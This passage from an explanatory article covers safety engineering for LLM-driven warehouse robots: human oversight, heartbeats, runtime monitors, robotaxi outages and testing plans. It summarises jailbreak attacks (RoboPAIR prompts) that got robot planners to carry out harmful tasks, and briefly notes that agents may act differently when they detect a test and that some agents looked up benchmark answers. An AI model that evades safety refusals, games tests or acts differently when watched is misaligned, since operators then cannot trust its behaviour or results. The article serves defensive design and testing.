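To save time, the platform might ask the supervisor only when the agents disagree. With the shared cause, at least one agent disagrees in about 22.5% of cases. If the agents vote on 240 routes an hour, the supervisor gets 54 alarms, or about one every 67 seconds. If each check takes a minute, the supervisor has time for almost nothing else.

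The majority would be wrong in only about one alarm out of 176, so a supervisor who always sided with it would be right more than 99% of the time and would have little reason to keep looking closely. This over-reliance is a sensible response to the platform's alarms, so telling the supervisor to pay more attention is unlikely to correct it.

The alarms also miss the worst cases. When glare misleads all five agents, they agree, so the supervisor gets no alarm. About 97% of the wrong decisions in this example are unanimous.

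Reviewing every decision works only if there are few decisions and the supervisor has evidence the agents didn't use. If the supervisor checks a live picture from a different camera and catches 90% of wrong decisions, the error rate falls from 5.1% to about 0.5%. If the supervisor approves half the requests without looking, the rate falls only to 2.8%. If the screen shows the drone photograph that misled the agents, the photograph may mislead the supervisor too.

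The time available also limits when a person can intervene. A person who needs 15 seconds to respond can approve opening the high-value store but can't stop a vehicle that will reach a worker in two seconds. ASD's ACSC warns more generally that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

### Four safeguards and the delay they add

The operator can also use a mix of models, add independent data or require one agent to argue against the majority. The table shows error rates for the five-agent vote with the shared cause when these safeguards are applied. The rates are calculated from the stated assumptions, not measured.

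| Safeguard | Assumption | Wrong decisions | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Half of each agent's errors are shared | 5.1% | None |
| Mixed models | Shared errors fall by half | 2.9% | 3.7 seconds if the slowest model needs 5.7 seconds instead of 2.0 |
| Required dissent | The dissenting agent has only the same photograph | About 5% | 4 seconds for an objection and a reply |
| One human approver | The approver has a live picture and catches 90% of errors | 0.5% | 15 to 60 seconds |
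| Independent data | A laser scanner misses 2% of blockages, independently of the agents | 0.1% | Less than 0.1 seconds |

Independent data is the best choice where a suitable sensor exists, because it is the fastest and most effective safeguard. But it needs equipment in every aisle, and a scanner can't tell whether a person at the store door has a legitimate reason to enter.

Mixed models are easier to add, but they may reduce shared errors by less than the assumed half, particularly if all the models see the same photograph. The operator also has to test and update several models instead of one.

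Requiring an agent to object is useful mainly if it leads to new evidence. The agent might point out that the dark patch in the photograph could be a pallet and ask for a picture from another angle, which Drone 2 may need 30 seconds to take. Without the new picture, the other agents can only repeat their first judgement. If an agent must object every time, the others will soon stop taking its objections seriously.

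Giving every agent a veto is stricter but no better. A blocked aisle would then be judged clear only if all five agents were wrong, which still happens in 5.0% of cases because of the shared cause. The vetoes would also close more than a quarter of the aisles that are clear.

For aisle 7, the operator should therefore spend money on the scanner before adding more agents. A human approver makes more sense for the high-value store, which opens so rarely that a minute's delay does little harm. The supervisor should look at the live picture and enter who is at the door before the screen shows the agents' recommendation.

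## Staying safe when contact is lost or a plan is unsafe

A supervisor's decision helps only if it reaches the machines. If the Wi-Fi fails while vehicle 4 is crossing aisle 9, nobody can tell the vehicle to stop for a worker who has fallen around the corner. Even when the connection works, the vehicle may receive a dangerous plan. In both cases, the equipment on board has to keep people safe without outside help.

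### Heartbeats and permissions that expire

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at a fixed interval to show that it is still working. If the receiver gets no heartbeat within a set time, called the timeout, it treats contact as lost.

The reservation system should send heartbeats itself, each time it finishes a round of checks. If the server's network software sends them instead, vehicle 4 will keep receiving heartbeats after the reservation system has crashed. Heartbeats need the same protection against forgery and replay as other messages. On the vehicle, a separate hardware timer should apply the brakes if the controller freezes, because frozen software can't detect missing heartbeats.

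A permission with an expiry time ends even if contact is lost. For example, the reservation system might tell vehicle 4 that it may use aisle 9 until 10:00:20. After that time, the vehicle must stand still unless it has a new permission. The vehicle needs only a clock to apply the expiry, whereas withdrawing the permission early requires a message that the network may lose.

The reservation system has to wait until the permission has certainly run out before giving the aisle to anyone else. If the permission lasts 20 seconds, the clocks differ by up to 0.1 seconds and braking takes one second, the system may have to wait up to 21.1 seconds after issuing it. Shorter permissions would free the aisle sooner, but the vehicle would have to renew them during the crossing, so it would stop more often on a poor network. Expiry also doesn't show that the aisle is empty, and the system must not send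 another vehicle in while vehicle 4 may be standing in the middle of it.

### Three missed heartbeats or five

Suppose the server sends a heartbeat every 0.1 seconds, the network loses 1% of them, and each loss is independent of the others. The average number of heartbeats before k are lost in a row is

N = (1 − p^k) / ((1 − p) × p^k)

where p is the probability of losing one. For three in a row, N is about 1.01 million. A vehicle that stops after three misses will therefore make a false stop about once every 28 hours, and the fleet of eight will have one every 3.5 hours. Waiting for five misses reduces this to one false stop per vehicle in 32 years. It also adds 0.2 seconds during which a vehicle that really has lost contact keeps driving, or 40 cm at 2 m/s.

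On these figures, five is clearly the better choice. But radio losses tend to come in bursts, for example when a vehicle passes behind steel shelving or switches between Wi-Fi access points. Suppose the average loss is still 1%, but after one lost heartbeat there is a 50% chance of losing the next. Bursts then average only two heartbeats, but the result is very different.

| Vehicle stops after | One false stop per vehicle, independent losses | One false stop per vehicle, losses in bursts | Stopping distance from 2 m/s |
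|---|---|---|---|
| 3 misses (0.3 s) | Every 28 hours | Every 80 seconds | 1.6 m |
| 5 misses (0.5 s) | Every 32 years | Every 5 minutes | 2.0 m |
| 14 misses (1.4 s) | Practically never | Every 46 hours | 3.8 m |

When losses come in bursts, the operator has to wait for 14 misses to do better than the original 28 hours, which more than doubles the stopping distance. An access point restart is worse because it can stop all eight vehicles at once. The operator should therefore base the timeout on the contact gaps measured in the building, not on the average loss.

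A vehicle could slow to 0.5 m/s after three missed heartbeats, rather than stop, and speed up again when they return. In the example with bursts, contact returns 0.2 seconds later on average, so a false alarm delays the vehicle by about a tenth of a second. If contact is lost, the vehicle soon slows enough to stop within 6 cm. It has to stop completely only when its permission runs out or its scanner detects something.

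### Letting an untrusted planner drive

A heartbeat shows that the planner is running, but not that its plans are safe. The Simplex design, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, lets a machine use a complex planner that nobody has proved correct. It keeps a simple, verified controller on standby and lets the planner act only while that controller could still bring the machine to a safe state.

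For vehicle 4, the simple controller does nothing except brake. A runtime monitor measures the gap to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds and lets the planner continue if

x ≥ v × τ + v² / (2a) + m

where x is the gap, v the speed, τ the time until the next check, a the braking rate and m a safety margin. At a top speed of 2 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s² and a margin of 0.5 m, the gap must be at least 0.2 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.7 m. Below that, the braking controller takes over. The monitor should return control only at a somewhat larger gap, or the vehicle will jerk back and forth between the two.

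The condition does not refer to the plan, so the vehicle stops in time even if the traffic agent is wrong or compromised, and engineers can replace the language model without verifying the brakes again.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are correct. A wet floor may halve the braking rate. A person may also walk towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, so the condition has to include the distance the person covers before the vehicle stops.

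| Situation | Gap at which the braking controller takes over |
|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle, dry floor | 1.7 m |
| Fixed obstacle, wet floor | 2.7 m |
| Approaching person, dry floor | 3.4 m |
| Approaching person, wet floor | 5.9 m |

A scanner with a range of 4 m can't meet the last requirement, so Vehicle 4 would have to slow to about 1.4 m/s whenever the floor might be wet and people might be near. Assuming the worst conditions everywhere would keep the vehicles slow all day, but a proof that assumes a dry floor won't hold after a spill.

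### A speed limit that shrinks with the distance

Simplex leaves the planner in full control until the last safe moment, then takes over completely. A control barrier function instead corrects the planner's commands gradually. It uses a quantity h that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the safety boundary, and it limits how fast h can fall.

For a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle, h can be the gap minus the smallest permitted gap:

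h = x − d

If the vehicle drives towards the obstacle at speed u, then h falls at the rate u. The rule is that h may never fall faster than α × h, where α is a constant that the designers choose. That gives a speed limit:

u ≤ α × (x − d)

With d = 0.5 m and α = 1 per second, the vehicle may drive at up to 2 m/s when the gap is 2.5 m, 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m and 0.25 m/s when it is 0.75 m. The limit reaches zero at 0.5 m, so a vehicle that obeys it never gets closer. The software compares this limit with the planner's command and uses the lower speed, which leaves the command unchanged when the vehicle is far from any obstacle.

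The brakes determine how large α can be. A vehicle that follows the limit has to brake at α × u. With α = 1, that is 2 m/s² at a speed of 2 m/s, which is the hardest vehicle 4 can brake. With α = 2, it could stay fast for longer, but it would then need to brake at 4 m/s² and would cross its barrier.

This method is slower near obstacles. Approaching from 2.5 m to 0.6 m takes about 3 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for a vehicle that brakes as late as possible. At a loading point that vehicles visit hundreds of times a day, the operator may prefer the Simplex switch.

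Neither method prevents vehicle 4 from parking in front of a fire exit, because a parked vehicle can block the exit while keeping a safe distance from everything around it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional methods of this kind often need precise rules for a known environment. Whether a spot is dangerous to occupy depends on what is there and what is happening.

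### RoboGuard: rules that depend on the scene

Ravichandran and colleagues built a monitor called RoboGuard for such cases. Its designers give it general rules in plain language. The tests used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. RoboGuard then works in two stages.

A language model first turns the general rules into specific ones for the current scene. It receives a list of the robot's possible actions and a map of places and objects, but never the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't prompt it directly. If the map shows a person in region 2, for example, the model might write "never go to region 2". It writes these in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against the rules, step by step. If the plan breaks a rule, the system replaces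 it with behaviour that satisfies the rules. Otherwise, the plan goes ahead unchanged.

The researchers tested RoboGuard on a robot planner that used GPT-4o. They chose seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander, and worded each in ten ways. Testing every wording in three kinds of simulated surroundings gave 210 trials per attack method. In one method, a program called RoboPAIR wrote prompts designed to get past the planner's own refusals.

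| Method | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR prompts | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

The fall from 92.3% to 2.3% applies to a robot under deliberate attack, since the unguarded planner refused nearly all plain requests. The last row matters to an operator facing a persistent attacker because, if attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds 5.2% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 13 attempts.

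On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR prompts led to all 35 harmful behaviours without RoboGuard and to none with it.

The monitor blocked no useful plans, but it was tested on only ten safe tasks, which involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. If each task counts as one independent trial, a monitor that wrongly blocks a quarter of all safe plans would still allow all ten in about one of every 18 such tests. The safe tasks were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. In a warehouse, many useful routes run close to people, and a cautious monitor is most likely to block those.

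RoboGuard's mathematical proof covers only the second stage. It shows that the robot will obey the rules the model wrote, but not that those rules are the right ones. The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable rules, for instance in trials where the model had to recognise that a hammer could serve as a weapon. In the office building tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when the researchers also made the model's output more random.

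Above all, the monitor needs an accurate map. In a trial where the attacker wanted the robot to run into a person, RoboGuard wrote no rule until the robot had found the person, because the map had contained nobody. That works if the robot is slow and sees people in time, but not if a worker is around the corner in aisle 7. If the map is based on a false report that aisle 7 is clear, RoboGuard will approve the route.

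Each check takes one call to a language model and about 4,300 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The warehouse's 240 routes an hour would therefore take about a million tokens an hour. Ravichandran and colleagues consider this light enough to run while the robot works, but they measure the load in tokens and calls rather than in seconds. They also write that temporal logic may be unsuitable where a machine's dynamics are critical. RoboGuard could therefore check each new route before vehicle 4 sets off, while the scanner and the braking controller handle whatever appears on the way.

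Huang and colleagues list SafePlan and RoboSafe, which are similar monitors for robots with language models. SafePlan checks both the request and the plan, and RoboSafe blocks or replans dangerous actions while the robot carries out a task. Huang and colleagues' own provenance gate only attaches warnings to messages, whereas RoboGuard can replace the plan. This probably helps explain RoboGuard's lower failure rate, although the two systems were tested on different tasks and attacks.

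### The night the traffic lights failed in San Francisco

When nothing else works, all these safeguards stop the machine. Many machines can stop at once, as Waymo's driverless taxis did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections in one day. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote employee before it goes, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

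In a filing to its regulator, Waymo (2026) describes how this broke down. The cars had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it manually after the rest. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

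The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation, found their route blocked. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor finally called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

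Robotaxis stopped more than 1,500 times. SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but 829 cars were in the area, so many must have stopped more than once.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Asking for help, as the cars were designed to do, is a good fallback when one car needs it, but a power cut leaves hundreds needing help at once. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. A small warehouse could have the same problem. If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to help one vehicle and all eight ask together, helping them all takes four minutes.

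Waymo could have cleared the streets sooner. Its representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the electricity company's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also tell the whole fleet about a power cut, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as its director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This shortens the queue by removing a human check. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without that check, but a person had probably confirmed many of them.

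Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). From July 2026, an existing California law requires operators to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. More remote operators would help with a failure like the one in December, but they cannot help a car that has lost its connection.

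### Wuhan and the stops of 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu came to a halt in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Nobody was reported injured.

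A Chinese column, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage more specifically to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the cars' "minimum risk strategy" of stopping where they were. Several drivers then ran into the back of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. A Korean report, 김's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026), also mentions rear-end collisions and says emergency call functions didn't work properly in some cars. No authority has confirmed the lost connection as the cause. If the column is right, a timeout worked as designed and created the danger, because a stationary car is a hazard on a fast road.

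China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles after the incident, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China had allowed them again by July. iFeng describes a draft national standard from June that would require the car's own system to handle the situation reasonably if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and would not let it leave the situation to remote staff.

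Waymo had smaller stoppages in 2026. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that some of its cars sat in holiday traffic on 4 July until their batteries ran out. If a stopped car keeps using power, stopping is a safe state only while the battery lasts. *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Waymo reduced its San Francisco fleet ahead of a storm on 18 November and then paused the service, but at least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets. Remote operators needed half an hour to move one of them to the side of the road. Before the next storms, the company paused its service from 23 November based on the forecast alone, according to *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026).

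Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake of driving on when they should have stopped. In May 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In November, California banned the company's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction zone (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the recent construction zone incidents. Changing only how readily the cars stop trades one error for the other, since more caution may block more streets and less may put more cars in floods and construction zones. Better information about the road would reduce both errors.

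### Stop, continue or do less

The warehouse operator has the advantage of controlling the whole floor and can decide in advance where each machine may stop. When a machine loses contact, it can stop, continue with its last plan or keep operating in a limited way.

| Machine | Stop | Continue on the last plan | Reduced operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | Safe in most places, dangerous in front of a fire exit | Clears the aisle, but no stop command can reach it | Drives at 0.5 m/s to the next permitted stopping place |
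| Drone | Falls if the motors stop; hovering drains the battery | Finishes its round with less charge for an emergency | Flies to the nearest landing area |
| Ordinary internal door | May stay shut in front of a vehicle or a person | May close on someone after an old command | Staff open it by hand |
| Door to the high-value store | Locked from outside, always opens from inside | An old "open" command could let a thief in | A guard opens it with a key |

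For the vehicles, the third option is best, provided that the scanner still works. The permission to use an aisle should cover the route to a permitted stopping place, so that a vehicle that loses contact can always get there. At 0.5 m/s, a vehicle takes a minute to travel a 30 m aisle, so a 20-second permission would run out on the way. The designers can issue longer permissions, which keep aisles closed for longer after a failure, or add stopping places every few metres, which takes up floor space. If the scanner fails too, the vehicle has to stop at once, wherever it is.

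The server, like the network, may fail. All eight vehicles then look for a stopping place at the same time, so the building needs at least eight places that don't block an exit or each other. When the server returns, it should restart the vehicles one at a time so that the supervisor doesn't get eight requests at once.

A drone can wait briefly before it gives up its task. Hovering through a 35.7-second outage, like the one in Zhan and colleagues' home system, would use about a fifth of a three-minute flight reserve. A ten-second limit on the wait would avoid many needless landings and leave most of the reserve for the flight to a landing area.

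The door to the high-value store should never operate on an old command, so each permission to open it should expire within seconds. The lock should then engage on the outside without waiting for a message.

Reduced operation also requires people who can take over. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to cover AI system failures in their existing emergency procedures. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. If the planning platform fails, staff will need to know how to move a 400 kg cart without it, so the operator should have them run part of the warehouse manually from time to time, even though this will slow deliveries.

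## Testing before release

Before the warehouse opens, its operator has to find out whether the agents, checks and fallbacks work together, and how often they fail. Tests are fairly good for the first purpose but much weaker for the second, because dangerous failures should be rare and most tests last only days or weeks.

### Five stages, from the bench to live aisles

The cheapest and least dangerous tests come first.

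| Stage | What the operator tests | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | One part at a time, such as the scanner with a dark coat in front of it | Whether the part meets its own specification | Faults that arise between parts |
| Simulation | All the agents, with simulated vehicles, people and network | Behaviour in thousands of layouts, including collisions | Whether real floors, cameras and people match the simulated ones |
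| Hardware in the loop | The real server, network and vehicle controllers, connected to simulated motors and sensors | Real delays, crashes and restarts | Grip, braking and sensor errors |
| Closed site | Real vehicles and drones, with dummies instead of people | Stopping distances, radio gaps, blind corners | What staff do when they are in a hurry |
| Supervised live use | Normal work, with someone ready to stop the vehicles | Shortcuts, odd requests, misunderstandings | Rare failures |

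If vehicle 4 skids on the closed site, engineers should add a slippery patch to the simulation so they can repeat the test cheaply after every update.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is especially useful with language models because physical time keeps passing while the model computes, whereas many simulators pause. Agents may also behave differently when they detect a test, so test messages should look like ordinary ones.

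### The same request, five times

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so a single success is weak evidence that it is reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. The table shows five of the twelve metrics they defined, with scores from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where they publish their results.

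| Metric | Calculation | Scores of the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| Robustness to faults | Success rate with failing tools, divided by the normal rate | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | Success rate with reworded requests, divided by the normal rate | 0.76–0.96 |
| Discrimination | Probability that the agent is more confident in a success than in a failure (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54–0.75 |
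| Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |

A task's outcome consistency is 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks and still scored 0.80, so an operator should always read this metric together with the success rate.

Across 24 months of model releases, success rates rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The low discrimination scores matter most for the warehouse, because a rule such as "ask the supervisor when unsure" works only if the agent is less sure when it is wrong. These agents' confidence was often little better than guessing at telling when they were wrong.

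Small error rates also add up. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes measuring how often all repeated trials succeed, with the correct lasting result and no side effects. If the traffic agent chooses 240 routes an hour and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, about 9% of hours will be error-free.

To include severity, Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score:

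S = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

In the safety score, a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent therefore scores 0.995 whether it commits minor violations in 2% of tasks or severe ones in 0.5%. In a warehouse, the minor violations might send vehicles on detours, while the severe ones might injure people. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but their safety score has the same weakness. An operator should instead report the number of violations at each severity level.

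None of these agents controlled a machine, and the researchers used another language model to judge the violations. They also found that agents could look up the answers to the assistant tasks in a file or online, and blocked access to both before their final runs. Warehouse testers should likewise store expected results where the agents can't read them.

### How far a simulated success carries over

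Simulators can overestimate or underestimate how well a robot will perform. Hickok (2026) built a detailed simulation of a low-cost robot arm for *SO-101 Bench* and tested five control programs both in the simulation and on the real arm. Every program did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports the opposite for a dish-stacking task. One program succeeded in 100% of real trials but 34% of simulated ones, and another succeeded in 40% of real trials but none of the simulated ones. An operator therefore can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a standard amount.

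Simulations are better at ranking programs. Hickok's simulation ranked all five programs in the same order as tests on the real arm, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But some of the differences on the real arm were small. An LLM agent that handed grasping to a second program succeeded in 29 of 45 real trials, and the second program alone succeeded in 24, a gap that chance could easily produce. Hickok also cites a comparison with 1,115 real trials in which SIMPLER, an established simulator, ranked programs poorly in a new setting, so a simulator that works for one building needs checking again before it is used for another.

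Even a correct ranking doesn't tell the operator whether the best program is good enough. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe a way to estimate the real success rate from a few real trials and many simulated ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real success rate ≈ average of (real − simulated result) over the paired trials + average of the additional simulated results

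Suppose vehicle 4 runs 40 randomly chosen layouts both on the closed site and in simulation, and succeeds in 80% of the site runs and 92% of the simulated ones. It also succeeds in 90% of a further 1,000 simulated layouts. Subtracting the 12-point gap between simulation and site gives an estimated real success rate of 78%. In experiments by Badithela and colleagues, this method reduced the hardware trials needed for an equally precise result by 20 to 25%, or eight to ten out of 40. It saves no trials if the simulator predicts real results too poorly.

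The method estimates an average, which is useful for deliveries per hour but not for accidents that happen once in a million hours. Averages can also hide differences that matter for safety. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that two programs with the same success rate may differ greatly in robustness and in how critical their failures are. For example, one vehicle may fail by stopping too early and another by stopping too late.

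### Breaking the messages on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults and measuring their effects. Netflix pioneered a form that disrupts a company's own live service, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to LLM agents. Only one of the six earlier agent benchmarks in its comparison included fault injection, and only in part.

*When Messages Go Wrong* reports tests of faults in messages between agents working on web, software and office tasks. Of the 15,882 runs in which an injected fault reached its target, 80.2% failed. Part of that figure comes from the design of the experiment. In two of the three team structures, evidence had only one route to the agent that made the decision, and the software didn't resend it if it was lost. Some runs also counted as failures because evidence was missing, even though the answer was correct.

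When a message with evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, every failure with a complete record produced an immediate warning. When part of the message's content was missing, 76.2% of the failures produced no immediate warning. A test plan that only drops and delays messages would miss this problem.

A second route for the evidence raised the success rate from about 3% to 53%. On a shared set of runs, adding that route recovered 19.3 to 27.0% of failures, while changing the language model recovered at most 4.5%. But a second route can also hide errors. In a smaller set of tests, every run with two routes succeeded, even though an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of them. The tester should therefore record what evidence each agent accepted as well as whether the cart arrived.

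Tests also need to include faults that persist. The researchers tested a safeguard that requested the evidence again when it looked wrong. With one route, it rescued all 18 runs in which only the first message was corrupted, but none of the 18 in which the fault also affected the replacements.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls. It saves matching records of runs with and without the faults, but people still have to compare the records.

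The table gives a plan for the warehouse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin, so that nobody can adjust them to fit a disappointing outcome. The limits in the table follow from the example's design, and a real operator would derive its own from its hazard analysis.

| Fault | How to cause it | Measured outcome | Pass limit |
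|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold back "aisle 7 clear" for 2, 6 and 40 seconds | Routes based on a report more than 5 seconds old | None |
| Drop | Cut the connection to the sensor at aisle 7 | Time until the aisle closes | 3 seconds |
| Reorder | Deliver an older "resume" after a newer "stop" | Movement after the stop | None |
| Duplicate | Resend a signed command to open the store | Number of openings | One |
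| Omit | Remove the field for people before the inspection agent's software signs the report | Value the reservation system uses | "Unknown", and the aisle stays closed |
| Falsify | Sign "aisle 7 clear" while a dummy is in the aisle | Vehicles that enter | None |
| Remove a robot | Switch off vehicle 4 in aisle 9 | Other vehicles sent into the aisle; time until another vehicle takes over the job | None; 60 seconds |
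| Replace a model | Give the traffic agent a different model | Unsafe commands that reach a vehicle; deliveries per hour | None; at most 5% fewer deliveries |
| Combine two faults | Cut the aisle sensor and send a false "clear" | Vehicles that enter | None |

A warehouse could meet most of these limits by stopping all movement, so the plan also needs a limit on lost work, such as requiring deliveries to return to 90% of normal within ten minutes after a fault ends. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* likewise lists successful recovery and time to safety among the results to report.

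The tester should also pair each run with an otherwise identical run without the fault, since the agents may fail for another reason. A planned fault may also never occur. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never reached their target, and the researchers excluded those runs from their analysis of the faults' effects.

Timing affects what a failed test means. *SSCBench* (2026), based on 1,191 runs with injected faults, argues that a tester can conclude that an agent ignored contrary evidence only if that evidence was visible before the agent first used the false claim. Suppose the traffic agent sends vehicle 4 into aisle 7 at 10:00:05 and the laser scanner reports an obstacle at 10:00:06. The test shows that the scanner reported late or that the system didn't wait for its report, but not that the agent disregards scanners. Engineers who overlooked the timing would spend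 their time rewriting the agent's instructions instead of fixing the timing problem.

### Attacking the whole team

Fault injection covers the failures that the designers thought of. The operator also needs testers who look for other failures. These testers shouldn't belong to the group that built the system or depend on its success. They should attack the whole team of agents, because Huang and colleagues' robots could pass individual safety tests and still lead one another into violations.

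The testers can start from three positions: as a visitor with a printed sign, as someone on the Wi-Fi without a key, and as an intruder who controls one agent and its valid key. Their goals should be physical, such as opening the high-value store, getting a vehicle into an aisle with a dummy in it, or stopping all deliveries for an hour. Liu and colleagues argue that testers have to trace the effect of a malicious request through the plan and the action to the final state of the surroundings, not just check whether the model agrees to it. An agent may agree to open the store while the lock stays shut, or refuse after an earlier message has opened it.

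Signs and stickers have to work when seen from a moving drone, at realistic distances and in the building's own light. Some tests should also last for several shifts, because Liu and colleagues note that a small error can change what a robot observes next and grow over time. The testers should know how the defences work and change their methods after each failure, as a determined attacker would.

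The operator can record how much access and how many hours the testers needed for each successful attack. A reasonable standard for passing is that two weeks of attacks from the first two positions achieve none of the goals, and that a stolen agent key gives an attacker only that agent's permissions. If testers who break in through the energy agent can delay charging but can't move a vehicle, the limits on the agent's authority have worked.

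Attackers choose the method they think most likely to succeed, so their attempts are not a random sample. Three hundred failed attacks therefore don't mean that the next one has a 99% chance of failing.

### What a clean test record proves

For accidental failures, a random sample is possible, and the calculation is simple. Suppose each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

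p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Some published attack experiments use five runs. A system that passes all five could still fail in almost half of all runs. Badithela and colleagues write that robot studies often report 20 to 40 hardware trials. A robot that succeeds in all 40 could still fail once in every 14 attempts.

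The eight single faults in the warehouse plan form 28 pairs. Testing each pair 300 times takes 8,400 trials, or 280 hours at two minutes each. That is feasible with hardware in the loop, where the trials can run overnight, but not with real vehicles and dummies that someone has to put back in place.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/t failures per hour after t hours without a failure. To show that a vehicle has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, an operator needs three million failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 robots that each run 16 hours a day accumulates 584,000 hours a year, so it would need about five years. The example's eight vehicles would need 64 years. A single dangerous failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Aviation's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is a thousand times stricter, at one catastrophic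 error per billion flight hours.

That five-year figure also depends on every hour being an independent test under the conditions the robots will meet later. 100 robots with the same software share its faults, so their hours are not independent. Robots in one building are also exposed to the same weather, shelving and staff habits. Suppose an operator runs 300 trials as 30 repeats of ten layouts, and each layout either always works or always fails. The operator then has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

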